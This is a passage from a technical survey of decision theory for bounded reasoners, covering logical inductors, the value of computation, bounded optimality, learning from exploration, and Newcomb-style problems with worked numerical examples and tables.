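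Demski therefore has no example of an agent that meets Kosoy's standard but chooses badly, which he would need to show that the standard is too weak. But Kosoy can't yet supply an agent that meets it in a rich world. She said in the same discussion that feasible algorithms with such bounds exist only for poor classes of hypotheses, such as environments with a few states, and can't exist for some large ones, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time. She hopes for a useful class in between, and takes the success of deep learning as a sign that there is one.

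Counterfactuals also remain part of Kosoy's programme. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* appeals for funds to hire a researcher and lists three current areas of work. The first is how learners exploit the fact that the world is made of reusable parts. The second uses infra-Bayesianism to analyse agents that have to model each other, aiming for a better theory of rational choice based on "well-founded notions of counterfactuals". The third is a theory of agents that reason about their own thinking, which she expects to explain both logical uncertainty and how to deal with traps.

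## The view that choosing what to compute is itself a decision

An agent that reasons about its own thinking has to choose what to think about. If it spends a day on one calculation, it can't spend that day on another, and sometimes it would do better to act at once. Several writers treat this choice as a decision like any other, which a theory of good decisions for limited agents has to cover.

Logical induction doesn't address the choice of what to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that one might want in a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics, and their algorithm has the first twelve. It lacks two that matter here, efficiency and the ability to focus on the questions a decision depends on and stop once the right choice is clear. They trace the idea of this ability to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1967 asked for a version of probability theory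 that takes the effort of thinking into account.

### What the trading criterion leaves out

A logical inductor learns settled facts from its deductive process. The theorem that inductors exist holds for any such process, no matter how slowly or in what order it reveals theorems. If the agent needs to know by tomorrow whether a certain large number is prime, it cannot direct the process to work on that question.

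The published algorithm also allocates its computing time on a fixed schedule. On day n it runs the first n traders on its list, and it gives the kth trader's orders a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so the twentieth trader trades at about a millionth of full size. The algorithm must still compute that trader's orders in full, because a trader that would make unlimited profits at full size would also make them at a millionth of the size. The schedule doesn't depend on whether a trader's sentences are relevant to the agent's choices.

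The criterion demands a great deal of calculation. An efficient program can list the sentences that correctly state each binary digit of π, because computing the nth digit takes time polynomial in n. By the theorem on efficiently listed provable sentences, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n must tend to a dollar. So from some day on, the inductor must be nearly certain of the nth digit on day n. The same is true for the digits of e and √2, and for every other list of theorems that an efficient program can produce. A person asked whether the millionth binary digit of π is 1 would say "50 per cent" unless something depended on the answer.

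The criterion requires every polynomial-time calculation but no slower ones, and it ignores how much computation they take. Suppose the question on day t is about the 2ᵗ-th digit, which on day 40 is digit number 1,099,511,627,776. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody seems to know whether there is a way to guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. If there isn't, no efficient trader can profit from these digits, and the inductor may leave their prices at about 50 cents.

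### A digit that costs something to compute

Offer the agent 0.6 for certain, or a bet that pays the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. Now add a third option. The agent can compute the digit first, at a cost of c, and then choose. The digit is 1 about half the time, in which case the agent takes the bet and gets 1. Otherwise it takes the 0.6. Computing first is therefore worth

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 − c = 0.8 − c.

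Without computing, the best the agent can do is take the 0.6, so computing pays only if c is below 0.2.

| Cost of computing | Agent that always computes earns | Agent that never computes earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both agents can have prices that no efficient trader exploits. For the agent that never computes, the deductive process can be the usual theorem prover. As far as anyone knows, the prover won't have reached the 2ᵗ-th digit by day t, so the price stays near 50 cents. For the agent that always computes, the deductive process can reveal the digit on day t, as soon as the agent has finished the calculation. If this agent uses an inductor of the kind Eisenstat proposed, which prices everything already revealed at a dollar, its price for "the digit is 1" will be exactly zero or a dollar. Each agent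 is a logical inductor relative to its own deductive process, whatever the cost of computing is. Yet the agent that never computes loses 0.19 a day by computing too little when c is 0.01, and the agent that always computes loses 0.3 a day by computing too much when c is 0.5.

How much an agent should compute also depends on x, the payoff of the sure option. Computing first is worth (1 + x)/2 − c, while choosing without computing is worth the larger of x and ½. Before the cost, computing therefore adds x/2 when x is below ½ and (1 − x)/2 when x is above ½. This gain is greatest at x = ½, where the agent has no idea which option is better, and falls to zero when x is 0 or 1. Suppose that computing costs 0.12 and that x alternates between 0.3 and 0.8 from day to day. Computing is worth doing on days when x is 0.3, because it adds 0.15 before the cost, but not on days when x is 0.8, because it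 adds only 0.10.

Standard decision theory can't reproduce this arithmetic, because its ideal agent already knows the digit. An exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concerns an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down, compute which turn is better, and then take it. If the computing takes any effort, turning left or turning right generally has a higher expected utility than computing. An agent that knows every logical consequence of its evidence is already certain which turn is better, so it would spend effort computing something it already knows.

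The conclusion is absurd when applied to people. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb in a few seconds unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note, which Watson can read with very little effort. As the theory is usually applied, Watson is already certain of the answer because it is a logical truth, so he would be wrong to make the effort to read the note.

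### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general account of the choice in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). The value of a computation is the expected utility of the action the agent would take after it, minus the expected utility of the action it would take now, minus the cost. For a computation k and actions a, with R standing for whatever result k gives,

VOC(k) = E[ max over a of E(U | a, R) ] − max over a of E(U | a) − cost(k).

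For the digit of π this is 0.8 − 0.6 − c. A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no benefit to offset its cost.

To use the formula, an agent needs probabilities for the result of a calculation it hasn't done, and a logical inductor provides them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an inductor's price for a sentence is close to what it expects its own price to be on a later day. But the value of computing depends on how far the price will move, which the expected later price doesn't show. Suppose the price of "the digit is 1" is 50 cents. A calculation that leaves it there is worth nothing, and one that moves it to zero or a dollar is worth 0.2, but the expected later price is 50 cents in both cases. The agent would also need the inductor's prices for sentences such as "tomorrow's price will be above 90 cents". An inductor has these prices, but the published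 algorithm doesn't use them to direct its own computation.

The agent also needs to know how long to keep thinking, but for an inductor there is no general way to find out. Suppose a program took any sentence and any margin, and gave a day after which the price would stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence were provable. You could then find out whether any sentence φ is provable by searching for a proof while checking the prices of φ on days later than the program's answers, for smaller and smaller margins. If φ is provable, the search succeeds. If it isn't, the limiting price of φ is below a dollar, so for some small margin you would find a price further than that margin below a dollar, and you would know that no proof exists. Since no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, this program can't exist. The agent can still estimate when its prices will become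 reliable.

### Looking one step ahead

An agent can usually do many different computations in many orders, so valuing every plan may take longer than any of the computations. Russell and Wefald therefore suggested an approximation in which the agent values each computation as if it would have to act immediately afterwards, does the one with the highest value, and stops when none has a positive value.

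This rule fails when steps are useful only together. Suppose the bet now pays 1 if two remote digits are both 1, which has probability ¼, and each digit costs c to compute. The sure option still pays 0.6. After computing one digit, the agent values the bet at either 0 or ½. Both are less than 0.6, so it would take the sure option either way. The value of computing one digit is therefore −c, and an agent that looks only one step ahead computes neither digit.

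An agent that computed both digits would win the bet a quarter of the time and take the 0.6 otherwise, which averages 0.7 − 2c. It can do better by computing one digit first and stopping if it is 0. Half the time it stops there with 0.6. The other half, it computes the other digit and expects 0.8 − c. Altogether it gets

½ × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 − c) − c = 0.7 − 1.5c.

| Cost per digit | One-step rule | Always computes both | Computes the second only if the first is 1 |
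|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.655 |
| 0.06 | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| 0.08 | 0.600 | 0.540 | 0.580 |

At a cost of 0.06, computing is worthwhile only for an agent that decides after each result whether to continue. Nicholas Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) treat computing as a sequential decision problem. The agent's state is what it currently believes, and its options are to run one more computation or to stop and act. You find the best policy by working backwards. In the example, you first work out what the agent should do when it knows both digits, then when it knows one, and finally whether it should start computing.

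The formulation also limits how much a sensible agent will think. If the agent knew both digits without computing, it would average 0.7 instead of 0.6. Computing can therefore gain it at most 0.1 on average, so under a good policy the deductions for computing can't average more than 0.1. If each step subtracts 0.01, a good policy takes at most ten steps on average, however many calculations are available.

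Working backwards through every state of belief is infeasible for most real problems because the number of states grows too quickly. Later researchers have looked for good approximations, and some have studied people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, for example, explain some human shortcuts as a good use of limited mental resources.

### A train of thought as a series of choices

Elga and Rayo apply the same idea to logical reasoning. They start from the fact that people can have information available for one purpose but not for another. Someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" may still fail to think of it when a crossword asks for a word ending in MT. So they give an agent a table with a separate set of probabilities for each kind of situation, instead of one set for all of them. When the agent attends to particular sentences, it enters a new situation where the obvious logical relations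 between those sentences become available, and it updates the whole table on those relations. It then chooses what to attend to next by maximising expected utility, as it would choose anything else.

In their example, Moriarty arranges for somebody to offer Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

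Watson could work through it like this.

1. "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is.
2. "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is.
3. If W is true, then "not (W and S)" can be true only if S is false.
4. The whole sentence therefore requires S to be both true and false, so it is a contradiction, and Watson should decline.

Suppose Watson gives the sentence a 25 per cent chance of being true before he thinks about it. The bet then looks worth 0.25 × £100 − £5 = £20. If he expects to find out the truth by thinking, he can expect 0.25 × £95 = £23.75, since he would decline the bet if the sentence turned out false. So by his estimate, the whole train of thought is worth up to £3.75. But step 1 only replaces a complicated expression with a simple one. Under the one-step rule, he should take the bet without thinking unless he thinks step 1 might push his probability below 5 per cent. On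 Elga and Rayo's account, Watson reaches the right answer if he values an insight for the later ones it makes possible.

### Deciding how to decide

A computation's value is itself something the agent has to work out, and working it out also takes time. Go back to the single digit and the sure 0.6. Suppose the agent doesn't know what computing the digit will cost, only that c is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If it computes without checking, it expects 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it shouldn't. If it could first find out the cost, it would compute only when c is 0.1, and would average

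½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.65.

Finding out is worth up to 0.05, but the agent may not know what it will cost either. If the cost is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.12, finding out without checking the cost first yields an average of 0.65 − 0.07 = 0.58, which is worse than taking the 0.6. Checking the cost first would be worth up to 0.015, provided the agent knew what the check would cost. The economist Barton Lipman described this regress in a 1991 paper whose title begins "How to decide how to decide how to…".

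The stakes in the example fall from 0.2 to 0.05 to 0.015, so an agent that stopped at any level would lose little. But stakes may not always fall this quickly, and the agent must also decide where to stop. Elga and Rayo accept that at some point an agent must choose an alternative without weighing the costs and benefits of how it reached that choice, and they leave the problem for further work.

One way to weaken the regress is to separate the standard for a good choice from the procedure for making it. Elga and Rayo use expected utility to evaluate Watson's choices, but Watson needn't calculate it himself. In any case, he couldn't compare the values of attending to sentences he doesn't yet have in mind. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same distinction, and adds that habits and plans can let you do what maximises expected utility with little mental effort. Once you have decided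 to go to the shop, you can follow the plan without reconsidering it at every step, unless you learn something surprising.

This explains how an agent can choose well without an endless calculation. But someone building such an agent still needs to know which habits to give it.

### Letting the designer choose the program

Russell and Devika Subramanian answered that question in 1995 with the idea of bounded optimality. They don't ask which action or computation is best. They ask which program is best, out of all those that a given machine can run. If V(l, M) is the expected utility that program l achieves when it runs on machine M in the environments it will face, then the boundedly optimal program is

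l* = the program l, among those M can run, for which V(l, M) is highest.

V already accounts for the time the program spends thinking, because the world keeps changing while it thinks. A program that deliberates too long therefore gets a lower V, and so does one that spends too long deciding whether to deliberate.

Suppose that computing the 2ᵗ-th digit costs 2ᵗ millionths of a unit on day t. The cost is 0.131 on day 17 and 0.262 on day 18, so computing is worthwhile through day 17 but not after that. Over the first 30 days, three possible programs earn the following.

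| Program | Total over 30 days |
|---|---|
| Always take the 0.6 | 18.00 |
| Compute the digit every day | −2,123.48 |
| Compute up to day 17, then take the 0.6 | 21.14 |

The best of the three contains the number 17 and does no reasoning about when to stop. The designer did that reasoning beforehand, and V doesn't include the computation this took. The regress therefore ends for the agent, but the designer still faces the rest of it.

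In the example, the program that computes for 17 days receives 3.14 more units of reward in total than the one that never computes. The difference in their average reward goes to zero as the number of days grows. Criteria that depend only on long-run averages, such as the BRIA criterion, therefore don't distinguish the two programs. Bounded optimality does, because it scores a program on the reward it actually receives.

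However, finding the best program is usually very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, bounded optimality differs from their own theory mainly in that it moves the decision from the agent to its designer, whereas a BRIA learns to make such decisions itself. They can therefore construct a BRIA for very general problems, while boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design. But a BRIA is guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may run into the paradoxes that the agent has escaped. For example, a rival might predict which of two programs the designer will install, and arrange for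 that program to earn 0 and the other to earn 1. A designer who knew every consequence of this, and always installed the better program, would face the same contradiction as the all-knowing agent in the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

### Letting the agent learn which computations pay

The designer can leave more of the work to the agent by treating a computation as an action whose results the agent observes. In one such setting, which Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning, the agent's environment includes a computer. The agent can start a program and observe its output, but while it waits, it gives up reward it could have been earning. A bound on the agent's regret then covers its use of the computer along with everything else it does, so the agent doesn't need a separate theory of how to think. The agent can also consider a hypothesis that would take too long to evaluate in its head,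 by running the relevant program on the computer.

Suppose that computing the digit reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05, but the agent doesn't know this. Each time it computes first, it ends up with 0.95 or 0.55 with equal probability, for an average of 0.75. After 16 trials, the average it has seen will usually be within about 0.05 of the true one. The sure option gives 0.6, so the agent can be fairly confident that computing first is better. If computing reduces the payoff by 0.5 instead, computing first averages 0.3, and the 16 trials lose about 4.8 units in total compared with the sure option.

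The agent does have to run those trials, because the problem of the two bills also applies to computations. Suppose an agent values "compute first" by its conditional expectation. A rich trader can keep that expectation at 0.5 when the true value is 0.75. The agent then takes the 0.6, the contracts conditional on computing lapse, and it never learns how little the calculation would have reduced its payoff. An agent can avoid this if it knows the size of that reduction and values the computation from the digit's unconditional price, since the digit is the same whether or not anyone computes it. But agents seldom know exactly how long a calculation will take or how useful it will be.

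A BRIA can handle the choice if "compute first" is one of its options. Oesterheld and colleagues don't work out this case, so the following is an illustration. Assume again that computing lowers the reward by 0.05 and that the agent itself can't predict the digits better than chance. Hypotheses that recommend computing first and promise slightly less than 0.75 then force the agent's average reward up to at least 0.75 in the long run. The argument is the same as for the blind bet, where the promises were slightly less than ½. The sure option and the blind bet both yield less than 0.75, so the agent must compute first on all but a vanishing share of days.

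If computing the digit reduces the reward by 0.3, computing first yields 0.5 on average. The hypothesis "take the 0.6, promise 0.6" always delivers what it promises, so the agent must average at least 0.6 and learns not to compute the digit. The agent still tests hypotheses such as "compute first, promise 0.9", but this one falls short of its promise by 0.4 on average, so the agent tests it on a smaller and smaller share of days.

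A hypothesis can also recommend computing only on some days. Suppose the sure amount alternates between 0.3 and 0.8 and computing costs 0.12. One hypothesis recommends computing on the 0.3 days, with a promise just below 0.53, and taking the 0.8 on the others. The agent must then average at least 0.665, compared with 0.65 if it never computed. The agent never has to calculate the value of a computation. It only compares promises with rewards, and hypotheses that recommend pointless computation lose money.

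Here the regress stops at the auction, a fixed routine that the agent never reconsiders. The rewards include no penalty for the auction's own running time, which on day t can be slightly longer than that of any hypothesis it judges. If the auction were so slow that the agent missed the chance to take the 0.6, the rewards would fall, but no hypothesis could win by proposing a faster auction.

Learning from trials also needs repetition, and it works best when costs are stable. In the example where the cost of the digit doubles every day, a hypothesis that had learned to compute from 17 profitable days would lose money on day 18, unless it had also learned how the cost was growing. For a single decision, such as one bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, there are no earlier trials to learn from. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limit. They say that no theory can give the best way to spend ten hours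 on a particular computer for every possible problem. They ask only that an agent that meets many problems should learn to handle them well.

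## Does an accidental trial show what a deliberate choice would bring?

Agents that learn from trials assume that an action has the same payoff in a trial as when the agent chooses it deliberately. This is true of the two bills and of remote digits of π. It can fail when the payoff depends on a forecast of what the agent will do, and on such problems the responses described so far lead to different actions.

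### A bonus for being expected to take the five

Garrabrant added a bonus to the choice between the bills:

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

The division serves only to keep the utility between 0 and 1. Without it, the agent gets the number on the bill it takes, plus a bonus of up to 100 that grows with the price of "the agent takes the five". This is Newcomb's problem with the agent's own inductor as the predictor, so the predictor has no information the agent lacks. An agent that reliably takes the five gets 105 a day, and one that reliably takes the ten gets 10.

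Suppose the agent explores with probability ε = 0.01 and at first takes the five except in trials. The inductor can't predict which days will be trials, so it prices "the agent takes the five" at 99 cents every day. On an ordinary day the agent gets 5 + 99 = 104. In a trial it takes the ten while the price is still 99 cents, so it gets 109. It learns that the ten pays 5 more and switches. The traders then learn of the switch, and the price falls.

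| Price of "the agent takes the five" | Five pays | Ten pays | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 cents | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| 50 cents | 55 | 60 | 57.50 |
| 1 cent | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

The agent can look up the day's price p before it chooses, so its conditional expectations are 5 + 100p and 10 + 100p. The ten pays 5 more at every price, so the agent keeps taking it.

These estimates are accurate, so no trader can profit by correcting them. In the original five-and-ten game, a rich trader made the agent lose half its reward. Here, if the agent never explored, a rich trader could keep the conditional expectation for the ten at 10, and the agent would take the five every day and collect 105. Exploration would bankrupt that trader, because the ten pays about 109 in trials.

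A causal decision theorist can say that the agent is right, since taking the ten is worth 5 more whatever the price is. Garrabrant counts the result as a failure because the agent misses the large bonus. The price forecasts what the agent's own program does, so a program that reliably takes the five collects the bonus every day. The agent can't learn this from the trials, because its action in a trial differs from the forecast.

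Garrabrant's explanation is that exploration gives the agent two ways of taking the same action. It may take the ten because it expects that choice to yield the most, or because the exploration clause triggered. These two ways may differ in how long they take to compute and, more importantly, in how well others can predict them.

The same thing happens when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful agent that tries to imitate it. Suppose the payoffs are the ones used earlier and the imitator cooperates with probability c, the probability it assigns to the agent cooperating. Cooperating then pays 0.75c and defecting pays 0.25 + 0.75c. If the agent starts out cooperating and c is 0.99, its trials of defection pay 0.99 instead of 0.74, so it learns to defect. The imitator then lowers its forecast. Once c has fallen to 0.01, the agent gets only about 0.26 by defecting, but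 that is still 0.25 more than it would get by cooperating.

### Evidential and causal versions of the agent

Demski examined two agents that each run a logical inductor and explore on days the inductor can't predict. The evidential agent values an action by its conditional expectation, as the simple agent does. The causal agent also conditions on the action being a trial. A random action should be unconnected to anyone's forecast, so this extra condition seems to make the agent a causal decision theorist.

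Each agent fails a problem that its theory should get right. The evidential agent fails Newcomb's problem, and the causal agent fails XOR Blackmail.

In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the small box again holds $1 and the big box up to $10, but the predictor now fills the big box with probability p, where p is the inductor's price for "the agent takes only the big box".

1. Exploration keeps both conditional expectations well defined and, in the long run, accurate.
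2. The inductor knows its own price p almost exactly, so supposing one action or the other doesn't change what it expects to find in the big box.
3. The evidential agent therefore expects 10p from the big box alone and 10p + 1 from both boxes, exactly as a causal theorist would.
4. It takes both boxes on every day that isn't a trial, p falls, and it gets a little over $1.

In XOR Blackmail, there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2. A researcher can predict both the disaster and what the agent will do. If either the disaster will happen or the agent will pay, but not both, she sends the agent a letter asking for a payment of 1. Paying doesn't prevent the disaster, so a causal theorist would refuse, but Demski's causal agent learns to pay.

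1. Sometimes a letter arrives and a trial makes the agent pay. The researcher foresaw the payment, so there is no disaster, and the agent loses 1.
2. Sometimes a letter arrives and a trial makes the agent refuse. The researcher foresaw that too, so she sent the letter because of a disaster, and the agent loses 2.
3. In trials, paying goes with the smaller loss. The agent therefore pays whenever it gets a letter.

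| Response to letters | Days with a letter | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 1% | 0.02 |
| Always pays | 99% | 1.01 |

The two agents usually behave alike, because an agent that has settled on one action takes the other only in trials. According to Demski, both agents take only the big box if the predictor knows their choice exactly, including in trials, and take both boxes if it knows only what they know. Both agents pay a perfect blackmailer and refuse a fallible one. So the predictor's ability to foresee the trials matters more than the decision theory.

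He later noticed that an agent can refuse to pay the researcher for what he considers a terrible reason: it refuses only because it is so sure that it will pay. Suppose the disaster strikes one day in 10,000, and the agent follows the chicken rule, so that it refuses whenever the price of "the agent refuses" is below a cent. If it paid on 2 per cent of days, about 200 letters would end in payment for each one that came with a disaster. After a letter, the price of "the agent refuses" would then be about half a cent, so the agent would refuse. It can therefore pay at most about 99 letters for each one it refuses, or on about one day in a hundred. On the other days without a disaster, the researcher finds that it would refuse and sends nothing. The agent loses about 0.01 a day.

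The same rule costs the agent money if it can see into the big box and a perfect predictor fills that box only when the agent would leave the small one. Whenever the agent sees a full box, it takes only that box, so the inductor becomes increasingly confident that it will. When the inductor's probability that the agent takes both falls below ε, the chicken rule would make the agent take both if it saw a full box, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only a finite number of times.

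### Trials that the predictor can see coming

One remedy is to make the trials easy to foresee. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considers exploring with a very predictable source of pseudorandomness. In Garrabrant's game, the agent would then see the payoffs it needed to learn. If everyone knows that today is a trial of the five, the price is close to a dollar and the agent gets 105. In a known trial of the ten, it gets 10.

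But the agent's own inductor can predict the trials too. It then predicts the agent's action each day, so the price of the other action is close to zero and a rich trader can again set the ratio to anything. Predictable trials also teach the agent the wrong lesson in a prisoner's dilemma against a self-interested player. If that player knows the agent is about to cooperate, it defects and the agent gets 0, so the agent learns to defect.

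Demski's answer to the second problem is to try out policies instead of actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its forecast of the other player's cooperation. Suppose the margin is 0.05, and the other player cooperates with probability q, which NicerBot forecasts correctly. For q up to 0.95, the other player's expected payoff is

0.25(1 − q) + 0.75(q + 0.05) = 0.2875 + 0.5q.

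Against NicerBot, a player who always defects gets about 0.29, and one who cooperates 95 per cent of the time gets about 0.76. Opponents who understand this will cooperate, so an agent that tries NicerBot will find that it does well. Two NicerBots raise each other's rate of cooperation until both cooperate fully.

The evidential and causal agents still defect against NicerBot, because they treat its forecast as fixed. A cleverer opponent might also defect on purpose until the agent learned a more generous policy. Demski suggests accepting these limits and turning to the first problem.

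### Deciding from earlier beliefs

The first problem calls for trials that the predictor can foresee but that the beliefs behind the agent's estimates can't. Demski's idea is to use an earlier stage of the same inductor. Nisan Stiennon's *Logical Counterfactuals and Differential Privacy* (2018) works this out for Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute more than the predictor:

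U_n = 1,000,000 × P_{n−1}(A_n = 1) + 1,000 if A_n = 2.

Here A_n = 1 means taking only the big box, and the predictor is the inductor as it was the day before. With ordinary exploration, an agent that usually takes only the big box gets 1,000,000 on most days and about 1,001,000 when a trial makes it take both. So it learns to take both, and then loses nearly all of the payoff it had been getting.

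Stiennon's agent uses prices from a much earlier stage k to decide whether to explore, and those prices can't yet be used to predict which days will be trials. By stage n − 1 the inductor can predict this, so the predictor foresees each trial. In a foreseen trial, taking both boxes pays 1,000 and taking only the big box pays 1,000,000. The agent learns these payoffs and takes only the big box.

Stiennon describes a problem with *early exploration* in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018). By stage n the agent knows that today isn't a trial, so the price of the action it won't take is negligible again. His first solution uses the estimate from stage k for any action whose current price is below some threshold, but that estimate leaves out everything the agent has learned since stage k.

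To show why this matters, he adds a bonus of 1,000,000 for taking both boxes on days when a sentence X is true. The predictor gives X even odds, and the agent knows by stage n whether X is true. Suppose the agent takes both boxes only when X is true, so that the predictor expects the big box alone half the time. On a day when X is false:

- The big box alone pays 500,000.
- The borrowed estimate for both boxes is 1,000 plus half of the bonus, or 501,000, because stage k doesn't know that X is false.

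The agent takes both boxes for a bonus that it knows isn't there, so it can't keep to the policy.

Choosing a whole policy at the early stage avoids this. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes an agent that uses the inductor's prices at an early stage f(n) to choose a program, which then chooses an action based on the prices at stage n. One such program takes both boxes only when X is true. It averages 1,000,500, compared with 1,000,000 for always taking only the big box.

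The method also works for XOR Blackmail. The agent chooses its policy before any letter arrives, and the policy doesn't affect the chance of a disaster. Refusing loses 0.02 a day and paying loses 1.01, so the agent refuses. In Garrabrant's game, the price at stage n already reflects the chosen policy, so "take the five" earns 105.

These successes depend on choosing f well. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent's policy on day 1,000,000 is based on its beliefs from day 1,000. A later stage would be better if those beliefs are still poor, but an earlier one is needed if the predictor has run the inductor for only 500 days and so can't foresee the agent's choice. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to pick the stage. One commenter proposed using an even earlier stage to choose how to use the early stage. Another replied that extra levels give more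 protection against learning things too soon, but also give the silliest beliefs more influence. Demski also argues that no choice of stage solves Troll Bridge.

Demski thinks agents that reason by proof can't copy this method. An early inductor can learn from experience to trust a predictor stronger than itself. A proof-based agent would have to settle on the big box early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes. He thinks the bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any moment meets both conditions.

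### Late knowledge with early uncertainty

Stiennon's second solution keeps the estimate for each action but adds late knowledge to it. He looks for a variable Y that carries what stage n knows about facts like X, and reveals nothing about the agent's action. He compares this to differential privacy, which concerns how to publish statistics without exposing any one person's data. The agent's estimate for an action that it is nearly certain not to take is then

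E_n[U | A = a] = Σ_y E_k[U | A = a, trial, Y = y] × P_n(Y = y | trial).

The first factor comes from the early stage, which has no information about whether there will be a trial, and the second comes from the late stage. If Y is X itself, then on a day when X is false, the estimate for both boxes is 1,000, and the agent correctly takes the big box.

Stiennon also stated a theorem that, for a broad class of such problems, some logical inductor lets this kind of agent do at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, up to an error that shrinks to zero. The proof gives a large budget to a trader who bets that the agent will take the best action, which makes the bet come true. But a rich trader kept the agent on the wrong bill in Garrabrant's example, so this kind of result shows only that some inductors do well.

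Stiennon later added that the article has major flaws. He had chosen Y to be as informative as possible about X when combined with the action, but the theorem and examples work only if Y is as informative as possible about X by itself. This difference can make the repair fail completely. Suppose that in trials X and the action behave like two separate coin tosses, and Y is whether they match. Y then gives no information about the action, while Y and the action together determine X. But the agent at stage n doesn't know which action a trial would have picked, so it gives Y even odds even when it knows that X is false. Its estimate for taking both boxes is then 501,000 again.

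His other correction is that it matters a great deal which facts X includes, and including many is not enough. The agent also needs someone to give it the right k. Stiennon hoped that traders could eventually work out Y for themselves.

### Putting whole strategies into a model

*Asymptotic decision theory* doesn't use trials. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), by the pseudonymous forum author Diffractor, explains it in terms of embedders. An embedder is a program that takes an agent as input and returns the payoff that agent would get, accounting for how any predictor would respond to it. An agent using the theory has a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies.

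1. It puts itself into each embedder and discards those whose expected payoff differs from the one it expects in reality. Diffractor calls this the reality filter.
2. For each embedder that remains, it works out the best strategy on its list and the payoff that strategy would get.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest such payoff and follows its best strategy.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the correct embedder runs the predictor on "always take the big box" and returns 1,000,000. For "always take both" it returns 1,000, so the agent takes the big box. If an embedder's estimate is too high, the agent gets less than it expected and the filter removes that embedder. A false belief about a strategy the agent doesn't use can't last either, because the agent can run the embedder on that strategy and check.

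The list of embedders must be finite. If it contained "the button gives n electric shocks and then pays 1 forever" for every n, then after each shock the next press would still pay under some embedder, and the agent would press the button forever. The theory also optimises each choice separately and doesn't handle sequences of choices.

The agent can do badly even with a finite list of strategies. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects this agent to leave. One box is plain, and the other is shiny and worth $10 itself. Other agents can work out that the money will be in the plain box. This agent keeps finding that the strategy it didn't follow would have earned $1,000, so it drifts between the two. If it takes the shiny box on 50.5 per cent of days, it averages about $5, while always taking the shiny box or always taking the plain one would have averaged $505.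 Diffractor uses this problem to refute a theorem from the original paper, which claimed that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list.

Another reason researchers had put the theory aside was that they believed it would crash into itself in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One embedder assumes that the other driver will learn to respond to whatever strategy you use, so it predicts that always going straight will make the other driver swerve. If both drivers rely on this embedder, they collide. Diffractor answered that the filter would remove the embedder because it predicts a win when the drivers actually crash. A commenter replied that the filter checks what the embedder predicts when the agent puts itself into it. In that case the embedder correctly predicts a crash, so it passes the filter and still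 predicts a win for the strategy of always going straight.

Diffractor conjectured that the agent does as well as it should if no embedder on its list makes it regret not optimising for another, but suspected that even this was false. A month later, the follow-up *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) reported a proof under further conditions, using a better filter. It also requires that putting an action into an embedder gives the same expectation as conditioning on that action, whenever the agent has a real chance of using that embedder. So the repaired theory again relies on conditional expectations, at least as a check.

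### What tests and regret lead to

Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem on guaranteed payoffs implies that a BRIA learns to take only the big box in Newcomb's problem. This requires a predictor that foresees every choice, including those the BRIA makes as tests, because otherwise the big box alone is not guaranteed to pay $10.

In Garrabrant's game, the same theorem leads to the other answer. Taking the ten always pays 10 + 100p. If some efficient hypothesis can compute the price p beforehand, then "take the ten, promise 10 + 100p" always keeps its promise, so the agent must eventually average at least as much as that hypothesis promises. Taking the five always pays 5 less, so the agent takes the ten on all but a vanishing share of days, and its reward falls towards 10. Testing choices instead of beliefs solves the problem of the two bills, but it doesn't make the agent value being predictable.

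If the predictor can run the agent's program and foresee its tests, the hypotheses can't look up a price in advance. "Take the ten, promise 106" then gets only 10 each time the agent tests it, while "take the five, promise 105" always gets the 105 it promises, so the agent takes the five.

A regret minimiser takes the ten in both cases, because the regret formula holds the forecast fixed and counts a loss of 5 for each day on which the agent takes the five. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method of repeating an action for a long batch of days would help if the market learned the schedule of batches. Each batch would then be a predictable trial, so the market would price the five at nearly a dollar throughout each batch of fives, and the agent would compare 105 with 10.

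### What would settle the matter

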